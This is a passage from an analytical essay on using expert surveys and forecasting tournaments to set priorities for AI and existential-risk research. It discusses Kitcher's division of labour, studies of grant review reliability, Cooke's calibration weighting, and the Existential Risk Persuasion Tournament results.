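The philosopher Larry Laudan, in *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), distinguished accepting a theory, which means treating it as if it were true, from pursuing it, which means spending time developing and testing it. He thought scientists should accept the approach that has solved the most problems, weighted by importance, but can reasonably pursue one that has solved few if it is making faster progress than its rivals. One of his examples is John Dalton's atomic theory from the early nineteenth century. It explained much less than the established chemistry of affinities between substances, but it was advancing quickly, so chemists could reasonably pursue it before they had good reason to accept it.

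Philosophers now call an idea pursuit-worthy if it deserves research effort, whether or not it is probably true. Will Fleisher, in *Pursuit and Inquisitive Reasons* (2022), discusses features that can make a theory worth pursuing without being evidence for it, such as being easy to test or suggesting new experiments. Jamie Shaw, in *On the Very Idea of Pursuitworthiness* (2022), draws on the philosopher Paul Feyerabend to question whether anyone can justify even minimal criteria of this kind. Scientists have, after all, revived ideas that earlier generations gave up. Funders can't wait for philosophers to settle the matter, because money spent on one idea isn't available for another.

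Stomach specialists in the early 1980s could have thought the bacterial theory of ulcers was probably false and still have wanted Barry Marshall and Robin Warren to test it. Growing bacteria from stomach samples was cheap, and a positive result would change the treatment of millions of people. A low probability reduces the expected benefit of a study, and some ideas are so unlikely that no realistic benefit would justify testing them. But a poll in which 90 percent of experts call a theory false doesn't show how unlikely they think it is, because each of them might be 60 percent sure or 99.9 percent sure.

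Polls that find widespread worry about a danger also don't show whether a particular response to it is worth pursuing. Nearly every doctor would agree that malaria is a serious disease, but a funder couldn't use their agreement to choose between bed nets and a vaccine, or to predict whether a given vaccine will work. Someone who accepts the AI researchers' 5 percent estimate could favour research on aligned AI, as Ord does, or delaying AI, the option that Cremer and Kemp accuse him of neglecting. Research can also make a danger worse. Scientists justify some experiments on dangerous pathogens as preparation for pandemics, but Gryphon Scientific thought accidents in these experiments might start one.

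### Why the less likely route can deserve the next worker

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher of science Philip Kitcher asks how a community should divide its effort among different ways to attack a problem. He imagines chemists who want to find the structure of a very important molecule and can either use X-rays or tinker with models. If they all choose the more promising method, nobody tries the other one, and the community has no backup if that choice was wrong.

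A small example shows how this works. Suppose everyone agrees that route A is the right one with probability 0.6 and route B with probability 0.2, which leaves a 0.2 chance that neither is. Each worker on the right route has an independent one-half chance of finding the answer, so n workers there succeed with probability 1 − 0.5^n. With a workers on A and b on B, the community's chance of success is

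0.6 × (1 − 0.5^a) + 0.2 × (1 − 0.5^b).

Each new worker on a route adds half as much as the one before:

| Worker on that route | Added chance of success on A | Added chance of success on B |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 2nd | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 3rd | 0.075 | 0.025 |
| 4th | 0.0375 | 0.0125 |

The first two workers should go to A. The third should go to B, even though everyone thinks A is three times as likely to be right, because a third worker on A would raise the chance of success by 7.5 percentage points and a first worker on B would raise it by 10. With ten workers, the best division is six on A and four on B, which gives a 78 percent chance of success, compared with 60 percent if all ten worked on A.

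If a pollster asked these ten people which route is right, all ten would say A. The poll would be accurate, but closing down B because of it would be a mistake.

Kitcher also argued that scientists' less noble motives can help. Researchers who only want to be on the right route will all choose A. If they want a prize instead, and everyone on the successful route has an equal chance of winning it, B becomes attractive once A is crowded. In the example, eight of ten prize-seekers choose A and two choose B, which gives the group a 75 percent chance of success.

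The result depends on how quickly extra workers stop being useful. If each worker on the right route had only a 5 percent chance of finding the answer, the first 22 workers should all go to A, and a small field would be right to leave B alone. With the original one-half chance, B should get the sixth worker even if its probability were only 0.02. People who cite Kitcher in defence of an unpopular agenda therefore need to show that the main route is already crowded. The same arithmetic can also weaken their case, since if A and B had four workers each, the next one would add three times as much on A as on B.

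A poll about which theory is true could at best supply the 0.6 and the 0.2. Dividing the workers also requires knowing how many people are on each route and how much one more person would add. In real cases, the routes also differ in cost and in the value of the answer.

### Can experts pick fruitful research?

Pollsters could ask experts directly which research deserves money. Funding agencies already do this when they send grant applications out for review, so there is evidence on how well experts answer.

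For *Low Agreement Among Reviewers Evaluating the Same NIH Grant Applications* (2018), Elizabeth Pier and colleagues imitated the review process of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of medical research. They had 43 experienced reviewers assess 25 real applications for cancer research. On average, two ratings of the same application were no closer together than ratings of two different applications. Reviewers also disagreed about which strengths and weaknesses an application had.

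However, all 25 applications were good. The NIH had funded 16 at the first attempt and the other nine after revision. *When Zero May Not Be Zero* (Erosheva, Martinková and Lee, 2021) shows that measured agreement can fall to zero when a study includes only the best proposals, even if reviewers agree fairly well across the full range. Reviewers may be able to tell strong applications from hopeless ones without being able to rank the strong ones.

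Expert reviewers have some ability to predict how productive research will be. In *Big Names or Big Ideas* (2015), Danielle Li and Leila Agha compared review scores with results for more than 130,000 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. After adjusting for the applicants' earlier records, they found that a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15 percent fewer citations, 7 percent fewer publications and 14 percent fewer patents building on the work.

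In *NIH Peer Review Percentile Scores Are Poorly Predictive of Grant Productivity*, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalysed 102,740 of the same grants, those with scores in the best 20 percent. Within that group, the scores did little to distinguish productive grants from unproductive ones. This doesn't contradict Li and Agha, because even a weak link between scores and results shows up clearly across 130,000 grants. But a panel that can fund only one application in ten has to choose among the best, where the link is least useful.

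Neither study can show whether the NIH was right to reject the applications it turned down. Citations are also an awkward measure for a minority agenda, because a field with few researchers has few people to cite its papers.

Kevin Boudreau and colleagues tested whether expert reviewers are biased against novel research, which would matter more to such an agenda. In an experiment at a leading medical school, reported in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), they randomly assigned 150 short research proposals to 142 expert reviewers and collected 2,130 evaluations. They counted a proposal as more novel if it combined medical subject terms that earlier papers had not combined. Highly novel proposals got lower scores. Reviewers also gave lower scores to proposals close to their own specialty, which one would not expect if they were promoting their own field. The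 low scores for novelty might be deserved, since unusual projects may fail more often. The experiment could not test this because it measured only scores, not later results.

A poll of several hundred experts would average out most of the random disagreement that Pier and colleagues found, but not a shared dislike of novelty. All these studies are about single projects that last a few years. Experts may find whole agendas easier to compare, because agendas differ more from each other than two good applications do, but nobody can check their choices for a long time.

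### The AAAI poll on scaling

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society for AI researchers, published a report on the future of the field (AAAI, 2025). A panel of 24 researchers wrote the report, which included a survey of the wider community. Of those who answered one question, 76 percent thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" will produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at almost any mental task. Scaling means using more computing power and data.

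The survey had 475 respondents. About a fifth were students, 67 percent gave academia as their main affiliation, and 19 percent worked in corporate research. Respondents chose which of the report's themes to answer questions about, so a percentage can be based on far fewer than 475 people. About 55 percent answered the questions on reasoning and 31 percent answered those on embodied AI, which covers robots and other systems that act in the physical world.

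The answers on embodied AI show why self-selection matters when people use a poll to rank agendas. Three-quarters of those who answered agreed that embodiment is important for the future of AI research. If everyone who skipped the theme disagreed, 23 percent of all respondents would agree. That assumption is extreme, but AAAI itself warns readers to keep the self-selection in mind.

Journalists treated the result on scaling as a verdict on the industry's strategy. Fortune (2025) reported that most academics in the field seemed to back Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who had said that nobody would reach human-level AI just by scaling up large language models. That is a fair reading of the answers, though perhaps not of the whole field, since anyone who doubts that scaling any current approach will work should also doubt that scaling language models will. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say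 We’re on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* went further, claiming that the field is pursuing AGI "the wrong way". Landymore's headline for *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions* ended with the words "Into a Dead End".

The question was whether scaling would be enough to reach AGI. A respondent could answer "very unlikely" and still believe that larger models may be a necessary part of a system that also needs some new idea, and that they may pay for themselves through products that fall well short of AGI. In Kitcher's terms, the result is a low estimate of the probability that one route leads to the goal by itself. If that estimate is right, it is a good reason to put more people on other routes, especially when scaling already receives most of the money, but a much weaker reason to stop work on scaling.

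The respondents seem to have drawn this distinction. In the same survey, 70 percent opposed halting research aimed at AGI until people can fully control such systems. Asked about priorities, 77 percent preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, while 23 percent preferred pursuing AGI directly. This second question at least concerns what researchers should do, but respondents had to choose between two aims that many laboratories would claim to combine.

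The phrase "current AI approaches" is also dated. When the report came out in March 2025, companies had recently begun to train language models to reason through problems at length, and respondents may have differed over whether that counted as scaling or as something new. The 76 percent of respondents were not judging methods that researchers developed later.

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) prefer polls that ask scientists to reflect on their own field, like AAAI's, to polls that ask for predictions. They also draw conclusions about priorities from their own survey, in which only 3 percent of AI researchers named existential risks as the one thing that most worried them about AI. They recommend that policymakers and researchers work on harms that already concern the public rather than speculate about future ones.

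Their recommendation may be sensible, but the 3 percent figure is weak support for it. Respondents could name only one worry, so their answers don't show what they thought of the others. Only 11 percent named even the most common worry, malicious use. In the survey that Ord cites, nearly half of the AI researchers wanted society to give AI safety research more priority, and a person can want that without extinction being one of their main worries.

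### The MIT ranking of AI risks

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used a more careful method to rank 24 risks. They ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The panel had 272 members from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds, which ran from September to November 2025.

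For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage to something like democracy on the scale of a civilisation. They did this once on the assumption that governments and organisations add no new measures against AI risks, and once on the assumption that they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". These were the five risks with the highest expected severity:

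| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5), no new measures | Chance of catastrophe, no new measures (95% interval) | Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities in AI systems | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
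| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

The order within the top five means very little, because the scores are almost equal and the intervals overlap. The ranking also depends on the question. Experts gave these ratings only for risks on which they claimed expertise, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. Overreliance on AI came twentieth by severity, but eighth when the whole panel picked three main concerns from all 24 risks.

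Recruitment probably favoured people who were already concerned. Saeri and colleagues sent 826 traceable invitations, which brought in 163 participants. The others came through professional networks and a public form where people could nominate themselves. The team acknowledges that such volunteers may worry more than other experts.

Even so, the study is useful evidence of which dangers specialists in AI risk consider worst, and a government could reasonably use it to decide what to examine first. A research funder, however, needs to know which measures would work and how tractable each risk is. Saeri and colleagues write that they asked about neither, and that their ranking therefore reflects perceived danger, not a comparison of costs and benefits.

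The gap between the two scenarios is an uncertain measure of tractability. With pragmatic measures, the estimated chance of catastrophe falls by more than half for competition, but by only about two-fifths for concentration of power. Each expert had to imagine what the measures would be. Saeri and colleagues add that the risks with the largest falls may have started higher, and that their design cannot separate this from tractability. The scenarios are also about what governments and companies could achieve together, which may be very different from what one more research team could.

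MIT's online summary, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, attributes to the experts three policy implications that go beyond their answers, including stronger controls and rules with enforcement. The experts did rate who is responsible for each risk, but Saeri and colleagues drew the implications themselves when discussing the results.

An earlier survey shows that asking about specific measures is not enough either. *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* (2023) invited 92 experts to rate 50 statements about what AGI companies should do, and 51 replied. On average they agreed with all 50. For example, 98 percent agreed that companies should assess risks before releasing a system. This is good evidence that the experts support the measures, but it doesn't help a company that can afford only ten of them decide which ten to choose. A more useful poll would state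 how much money and how many people each option already has, and have each expert divide a fixed budget among the options.

### Should funders follow the consensus?

If funders followed expert opinion closely, research that few experts find promising would get no funding. Some problems are neglected because most experts think they don't matter, so a funder who waits for experts to agree will rarely be the first to support work on them. High-risk projects face the same difficulty, as the low scores given to novel proposals in Boudreau's experiment suggest.

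Holden Karnofsky made this case for the foundation Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, in *Hits-Based Giving* (2016). He wrote that the foundation was open to projects with a more than 90 percent chance of failure if success would be valuable enough. One of his examples is the contraceptive pill. Katharine McCormick, a wealthy supporter of women's rights, paid for most of the early research in the 1950s, when governments and companies wanted little to do with it.

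However, people remember McCormick because the pill worked. The Gates Foundation led a roughly $575 million effort to improve American schools by changing how they evaluate and reward teachers. Stecher and colleagues at the RAND Corporation (2018) found in *Improving Teaching Effectiveness* that it mostly failed to achieve its goals for students. A large funder's mistake can affect everyone who depends on its money, and researchers who know what it likes have a reason to propose more of the same. Depending on one donor is also risky in itself. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, research groups lost grants that its charitable fund had promised them.

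Powerful individuals can narrow a field even without controlling its money. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active. After a death, the scientist's collaborators published less in the field and outsiders published more. The outsiders' papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. This somewhat supports Cremer and Kemp's wish to involve a wider range of people in existential risk research, though it doesn't show that a vote would have chosen the outsiders' work.

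Consensus can leave room for minority routes. In the example with routes A and B, all ten workers would vote for A if asked which route is right, but for B if asked where the third worker would add most. Much of the damage that people attribute to consensus may come from asking experts which route is right when the decision is where the next grant should go.

Some funders also use expert judgment without requiring agreement. The Health Research Council of New Zealand has reviewers check whether proposals for its Explorer Grants meet the criteria, then picks at random among those that do. In one programme of the Danish Villum Foundation, each reviewer can choose one proposal for funding even if every other reviewer dislikes it.

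## How accurate have polled experts been when their answers could be checked?

Ord's 1 in 10 estimate for AI and the biosecurity study's cost per life-year both start from probabilities that experts supplied. Nobody can check an expert's answer about human extinction by waiting for the result. But experts in many fields have forecast events whose outcomes are now known, or estimated quantities that were later measured. Individual experts often do badly on such questions, and groups do considerably better.

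### Cooke's classical model

In the late 1980s the mathematician Roger Cooke developed the classical model, a form of structured elicitation in which an analyst tests the experts before using their answers. Volcanologists relied on it during the long eruption on the Caribbean island of Montserrat, and the World Health Organization used it to study foodborne diseases.

The analyst asks a panel two sets of questions. One set covers unknowns that matter for the decision, such as how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. The other contains calibration questions from the same field, whose answers the experts don't know but the analyst does or soon will. For every question, each expert gives a median and a range. The truth should have a 5 percent chance of falling below the range and a 5 percent chance of falling above it.

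The median and the two ends of the range divide the possible answers into four bands, and over many questions the truth should land in them 5, 45, 45 and 5 percent of the time. Call these expected shares p₁ to p₄, the observed shares s₁ to s₄, and the number of calibration questions N. The analyst computes

2N × [s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)],

which is zero for a perfect match and grows as the shares diverge. The chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom then gives the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck. That chance is the expert's calibration score.

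With ten questions, the truth should fall outside a good expert's ranges about once. An expert who misses twice, once at each end, and whose other eight answers split evenly around the median, scores 0.83. With the same symmetry, four misses score 0.10 and six score 0.002. An expert can therefore miss four questions out of ten and still pass at the usual 5 percent threshold.

An expert could avoid misses by giving very wide ranges, so the analyst also scores informativeness, which is higher the more narrowly an expert concentrates probability within the span of the whole panel's answers. Each expert's weight is the calibration score multiplied by the informativeness score. The weight depends mostly on calibration, because calibration scores within one panel often differ by a factor of thousands. Experts below a cutoff get no weight, and the analyst chooses the cutoff that gives the combined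 panel the best score.

The analyst then averages the experts' probability distributions rather than the ends of their ranges. Suppose one expert is 90 percent sure that a quantity lies between 0 and 1, and another is 90 percent sure that it lies between 10 and 11. Averaging the ends of the ranges gives 5 to 6, a range to which each expert assigns at most a 10 percent chance. Averaging the distributions leaves substantial probability on both experts' ranges.

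### Most experts fail the test, but panels usually pass

*Expert elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) reports that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 studies were well calibrated. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extends the collection to 49 studies, with 530 experts and 580 calibration questions. About three-quarters of these experts failed a calibration test at the 5 percent level, although the questions came from their own fields.

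To test how much of the difference between experts could be luck, Cooke and his co-authors randomly shuffled the answers among the members of each panel, a thousand times per study, and recalculated the scores. If experts differed only by luck, the real panel's average calibration should have exceeded that of 95 percent of the shuffled versions in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. The researchers estimate that luck could explain the differences in only about a fifth of the panels.

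Giving the better experts more weight should therefore help. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, found that panels weighted this way beat equally weighted ones in 32 of 33 studies, but this comparison used the same questions to set the weights and to judge the result. When they set the weights on 80 percent of the calibration questions and tested them on the rest, the weighted panels did better in 26 of the 33. In the larger collection, they did better in 42 of 49.

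Weighting's advantage is smaller than these counts suggest. On the questions held back for testing, the weighted panels had an average calibration score of 0.43 and the equally weighted ones 0.54, where a perfect forecaster would average 0.5. Weighting came out ahead because its ranges were much narrower. The test sets were small, often two or three questions, so they were unlikely to reveal moderate miscalibration. Even so, giving equal weight to the distributions of mostly overconfident experts produced respectable ranges, because the experts' disagreement widened the combined range.

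Cooke and colleagues also compared single best guesses. The average of the experts' medians typically had 1.65 times the error of the weighted panel and 1.46 times the error of the equally weighted panel. Most of the improvement came from asking experts for ranges and combining them into one distribution, and the weights reduced the error only a little further. In one study for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The correct number was 200. The experts' medians averaged 533, while both combined distributions had medians close to 200.

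Cooke invented the method and co-wrote all three reviews, and researchers who checked it independently got mixed results. Robert Clemen found that weighting did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage in 28 studies but none when they expanded the set to 40. They removed one question at a time, reset the weights and predicted the missing answer. Colson and Cooke object that this procedure is biased against weighting. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80 percent chance of heads, another gives it 20 percent, and the coin lands heads and tails equally often. The two experts deserve equal weight, but removing one tail gives the first expert four times the weight of the second, so the panel gives the missing tail only a 32 percent chance. The objection is sound, and the later test on 20 percent of the questions reduces the bias but doesn't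 eliminate it.

Neither the 2008 conference survey nor the machine learning survey that Ord cites weighted its respondents by their answers to calibration questions. Cooke and colleagues advise against mailing questionnaires to a large group to measure uncertainty. Given their data, the lack of weights seems a smaller fault than the lack of any test, because without a test readers can't tell whether a field's experts resemble the quarter who passed or the three-quarters who failed.

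### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which the psychologist Philip Tetlock and others founded, used a different form of structured elicitation to study extinction. From June to October 2022, it ran a tournament with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Superforecasters are people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on questions about the next year or so.

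The Institute found its experts through advertisements, university departments, research laboratories and organisations that work on existential risk. Williams, who wrote up the biological questions with the Institute, says that its 14 biorisk experts are unlikely to represent their field, because the Institute recruited partly through circles already concerned about extinction. Only seven of the 14 completed the final survey, compared with 73 of the 89 superforecasters.

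Participants first made forecasts alone. They then worked in teams made up entirely of experts or entirely of superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. They could revise their forecasts throughout. The Institute rewarded both accuracy on questions it could score and explanations that helped others forecast more accurately. Because nobody can score a forecast for 2100 in time, it also had participants predict what others would say.

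Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks* presented the results in 2023. "Extinction" meant a world population below 5,000, and "catastrophe" the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. These were the final medians, with the AI rows showing only the experts on AI:

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
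| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |

The two groups' estimates differed by a factor of about two for catastrophe in general and about eight for extinction from AI. Even the experts' estimate of 6 percent for extinction from any cause is less than a third of the 19 percent from the Oxford conference, although both the experts and the conference participants included many people with an interest in the subject.

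Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) write in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. They think this would be puzzling if participants weighed evidence impartially, but less so if people look for support for what they already believe, especially when nobody will soon prove them wrong. In line with this, the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated other people's long-range forecasts.

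The gap may have persisted for reasons that reflect less badly on the participants. They put very different amounts of effort into the team discussions, and many must have already considered the main arguments about AI, so hearing them again gave them no reason to change their forecasts. Still, if the gap were due to one side's ignorance of the other's arguments, the tournament should have narrowed it. A later project by the Forecasting Research Institute, in which people worried about AI and sceptics looked for the sources of their disagreement, also left a large gap. The Institute reports that the median worried participant gave a 32 percent chance that more than 60 percent of humanity would die within some five-year period before 2100, while the median sceptic gave 1 percent.

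### Who was right about the questions that have resolved?

By mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute knew the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. It published a check of the forecasts against those answers that September, and its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarises the results. Experts answering questions in their own fields were about as accurate as superforecasters. Both groups did far better than a sample of the educated public, whose accuracy was about what one would expect from the worst 3 percent of tournament participants.

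Both groups underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. The table shows the probability each group gave to what actually happened on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025:

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
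| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These four questions aren't independent, because language models improved faster than expected in general, and someone who foresaw that would have done well on all four. Multiplying the ratios to get about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour would therefore overstate the evidence. Treated as a single question, the results favour the experts by roughly 2 or 4 to 1, which is a reason to give them more weight on the speed of AI progress but is far from decisive.

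The experts did worse on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, when the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Experts in both fields expected faster technical change than the superforecasters did. Since that proved right for AI but wrong for climate technology, the AI experts' advantage may come partly from a general optimism about their own field.

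Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat either of two simple rules, predicting no change or extending the current trend. Many questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly, which suits such rules. The median of all the forecasts did much better than a typical individual and perhaps slightly better than the no-change rule, but there was no sign that it beat the trend rule. This is encouraging for the use of polls, which usually report a median, but it also means readers should compare an expert forecast with the current trend before concluding that it reflects special insight.

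### A continuing panel on AI

The Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in November 2025. It regularly asks computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry, policy specialists and superforecasters about the progress and effects of AI. Repeating questions shows whether people change their minds, and asking about the near future builds a record of their accuracy that a single poll cannot provide.

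The early signs resemble the tournament's. In 2026 the Institute said that recent results on AI tests suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. Its chief executive wrote on a forum that he was "underwhelmed" by the accuracy of typical experts and superforecasters on AI capabilities, except in studies of uplift, which measure how much AI helps people perform a task. He found the record less clear on the speed of AI adoption, its effects on society and its dangers. The Institute hopes to use the panel to identify the best forecasters of AI, which would bring it closer to Cooke's method.

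Forecasters do not always underestimate AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* checked another set of forecasts, made about a year ahead. The median forecasts were roughly right on two AI tests, fairly close on two more, and 20 percentage points too low on a fifth, a cybersecurity test. The tournament's participants forecast about two or three years ahead, and when people underestimate a fast trend, their errors grow the longer the trend continues.

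### Experts as judges of experiments

Researchers have also tested experts on the results of studies in their own disciplines. In *Predicting Experimental Results* (2018), the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope had 208 academics predict how hard people would work at a tedious keyboard task under 15 incentives. Their average forecast was close to the results and more accurate than 96 percent of the individual forecasts. Academic rank, citations and field did not predict who would be accurate. Experts came closer than non-experts to the actual numbers, but non-experts were just as good at ranking the incentives.

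For a 2018 study, Colin Camerer and colleagues repeated 21 social science experiments published in *Nature* and *Science*. Before seeing the results, other researchers estimated the chance that each finding would hold up. Their estimates averaged about 61 percent, and 13 of the 21 findings (62 percent) held up. The estimates also distinguished well between the findings that held up and those that did not. In an earlier study of 18 economics experiments, the researchers surveyed expected about 71 percent of the findings to hold up, but 61 percent did.

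A group of experts can produce good probabilities when its members know many similar cases. Researchers have seen hundreds of experiments succeed or fail, and DellaVigna and Pope told their forecasters the results of three incentives before they made their predictions. Experts on extinction have no such cases to learn from. The finding about citations is still relevant to them, because it suggests that inviting only the most eminent people does not by itself make a poll more accurate.

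### Can short-range accuracy tell us about 2100?

Nobody can score forecasts of human extinction by 2100 soon enough for the results to be useful, and if humanity does die out, nobody will be left to score them. Before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) noted in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that feedback is slow and that near-term events that can stand in for long-run outcomes are hard to find. The accuracy of extinction estimates therefore has to be judged from answers to other questions.

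There is a decent case for relying on experts' records on questions that can be checked. Cooke's shuffling test shows that some experts are better than others at judging their own uncertainty, and a person who gives ranges that are too narrow on ten questions will probably do so on the eleventh. Some near-term questions are also steps in the argument about extinction. For example, forecasts of AI progress bear directly on Ord's estimate of a one in two chance of human-level AI this century, and people who have repeatedly underestimated progress should probably raise their estimate of that chance.

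The Institute found correlations close to zero between tournament participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of every long-run risk it examined. More accurate participants tended toward neither higher nor lower estimates, as they should have if good forecasters shared a view about long-run risk. This may partly reflect how few questions had resolved, but for now nobody can settle the gap between estimates of AI extinction risk by siding with the better forecasters.

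Forecasts of rare events also take a very large number of trials to check. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 38 independent disasters a 3 percent chance and another gives each a 0.38 percent chance, the two medians for AI extinction. If none of the disasters happens, the second forecaster looks better. But even if 3 percent were correct, there would be about a 31 percent chance of seeing none of the 38, so the record is only weak evidence against the first forecaster. About 100 disasters would all have to fail to occur before 3 percent became implausible at the usual 5 percent level. Someone who gives a low probability to everything can also look accurate over a short record without disasters.

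Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolved within about a year, and their advantage shrank on questions that took longer to resolve. The resolved questions give a modest reason to trust the AI experts over the superforecasters about how soon human-level AI will arrive, but almost no reason to trust them more about whether it would take control.

### Beard, Rowe and Fox on the choice of method

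If nobody can validate the estimates directly, researchers can still compare how well different methods handle evidence and uncertainty. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) compared the methods behind 67 published estimates of existential hazards. Nearly half of the sources, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on someone's opinion without direct reference to data, a model or an analytical argument. The ratings below are the team's informal judgments. "Usefulness" covers credibility and value for policy, and "accessibility" covers how easily a small research group can apply the method.

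| Method | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty | Accessibility | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person's opinion | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Simple survey of experts | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Weighted panel, such as Cooke's | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Training and structured discussion | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Adapting a large scientific model | High | High | Very low | High |

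They prefer informal polls to be replaced by structured methods that improve experts' answers, such as training in probability or the Delphi method that the MIT team used to rank AI risks. They don't favour weighting experts by their past accuracy, which they rate no better than a simple survey and harder to carry out. They accept that Cooke's weighting method beats simple averages elsewhere, but saw no obvious way to tell whether experts who do well on short-term questions also do well on questions about extinction. The tournament later tested for such a link and did not find one.

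Beard and colleagues complain that most surveys are conducted with little concern for the diversity of respondents, sound statistics or uncertainty, though they exempt the machine learning survey by Grace and her co-authors. Participants in surveys at conferences may also influence each other. Structured discussion doesn't make opinions independent either, and it can push a group towards the views of its most extreme members. But it requires experts to explain their answers and consider information from other disciplines before they settle on a number.

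An interviewer can also find out what a refusal to answer means. When David Manheim asked infectious disease specialists about a natural disease that kills a billion people, they tended to dismiss the idea. When he asked what fundamental reason ruled it out and what properties such a disease would need, most gave useful estimates. The one who still called it impossible explained that public health measures would always stop it in time. Such explanations would have helped Sandberg and Bostrom interpret the blank answers in their survey.

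How accurate a poll must be depends on its purpose. Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, point out that a cost-benefit calculation requires an accurate probability, while setting priorities may only require knowing which danger is more likely. The tournament's groups disagreed widely about how large the risks were, but Williams reports that all of them thought biological threats were less likely than AI or nuclear weapons to cause a catastrophe or extinction. A funder choosing between these dangers could use that shared ranking, but Millett and Snyder-Beattie needed the actual probability for their formula.

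## How much do wording and non-response change what AI researchers appear to believe?

Millett and Snyder-Beattie took their probabilities for pandemics from a survey at one conference. People who need a probability for AI usually turn to the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, California, have run four times. Ord cites the first edition. AI researchers may be wrong about the danger, and the published figures may not even show what they believe, because a different wording might have produced different answers and most of the people invited never replied.

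### Four editions since 2016

AI Impacts has kept nearly all its survey questions the same and mainly changed whom it invites. In 2016 it drew its sample from researchers who had published at the previous year's meetings of NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. In 2022 it invited a random half of those who had published at the 2021 meetings. It added three more conferences and a journal for the October 2023 survey, and used the same six venues again in December 2024. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reported the results of that latest edition only in September 2026.

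| Edition | Researchers emailed | Responses | Response rate | 50% date for machines that outperform humans at every task | Median chance that AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,634 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | not asked |
| 2022 | about 4,270 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 5% |
| October 2023 | 20,066 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 5% |
| December 2024 | 19,874 | 2,052 | 10% | 2042 | 10% |

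The 2023 response rate excludes 1,607 addresses that didn't work. For the latest edition, AI Impacts removed the answers of people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580 of the 2,052 responses, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site. The true response rate therefore depends on how many of the people who didn't reply were also invited by mistake.

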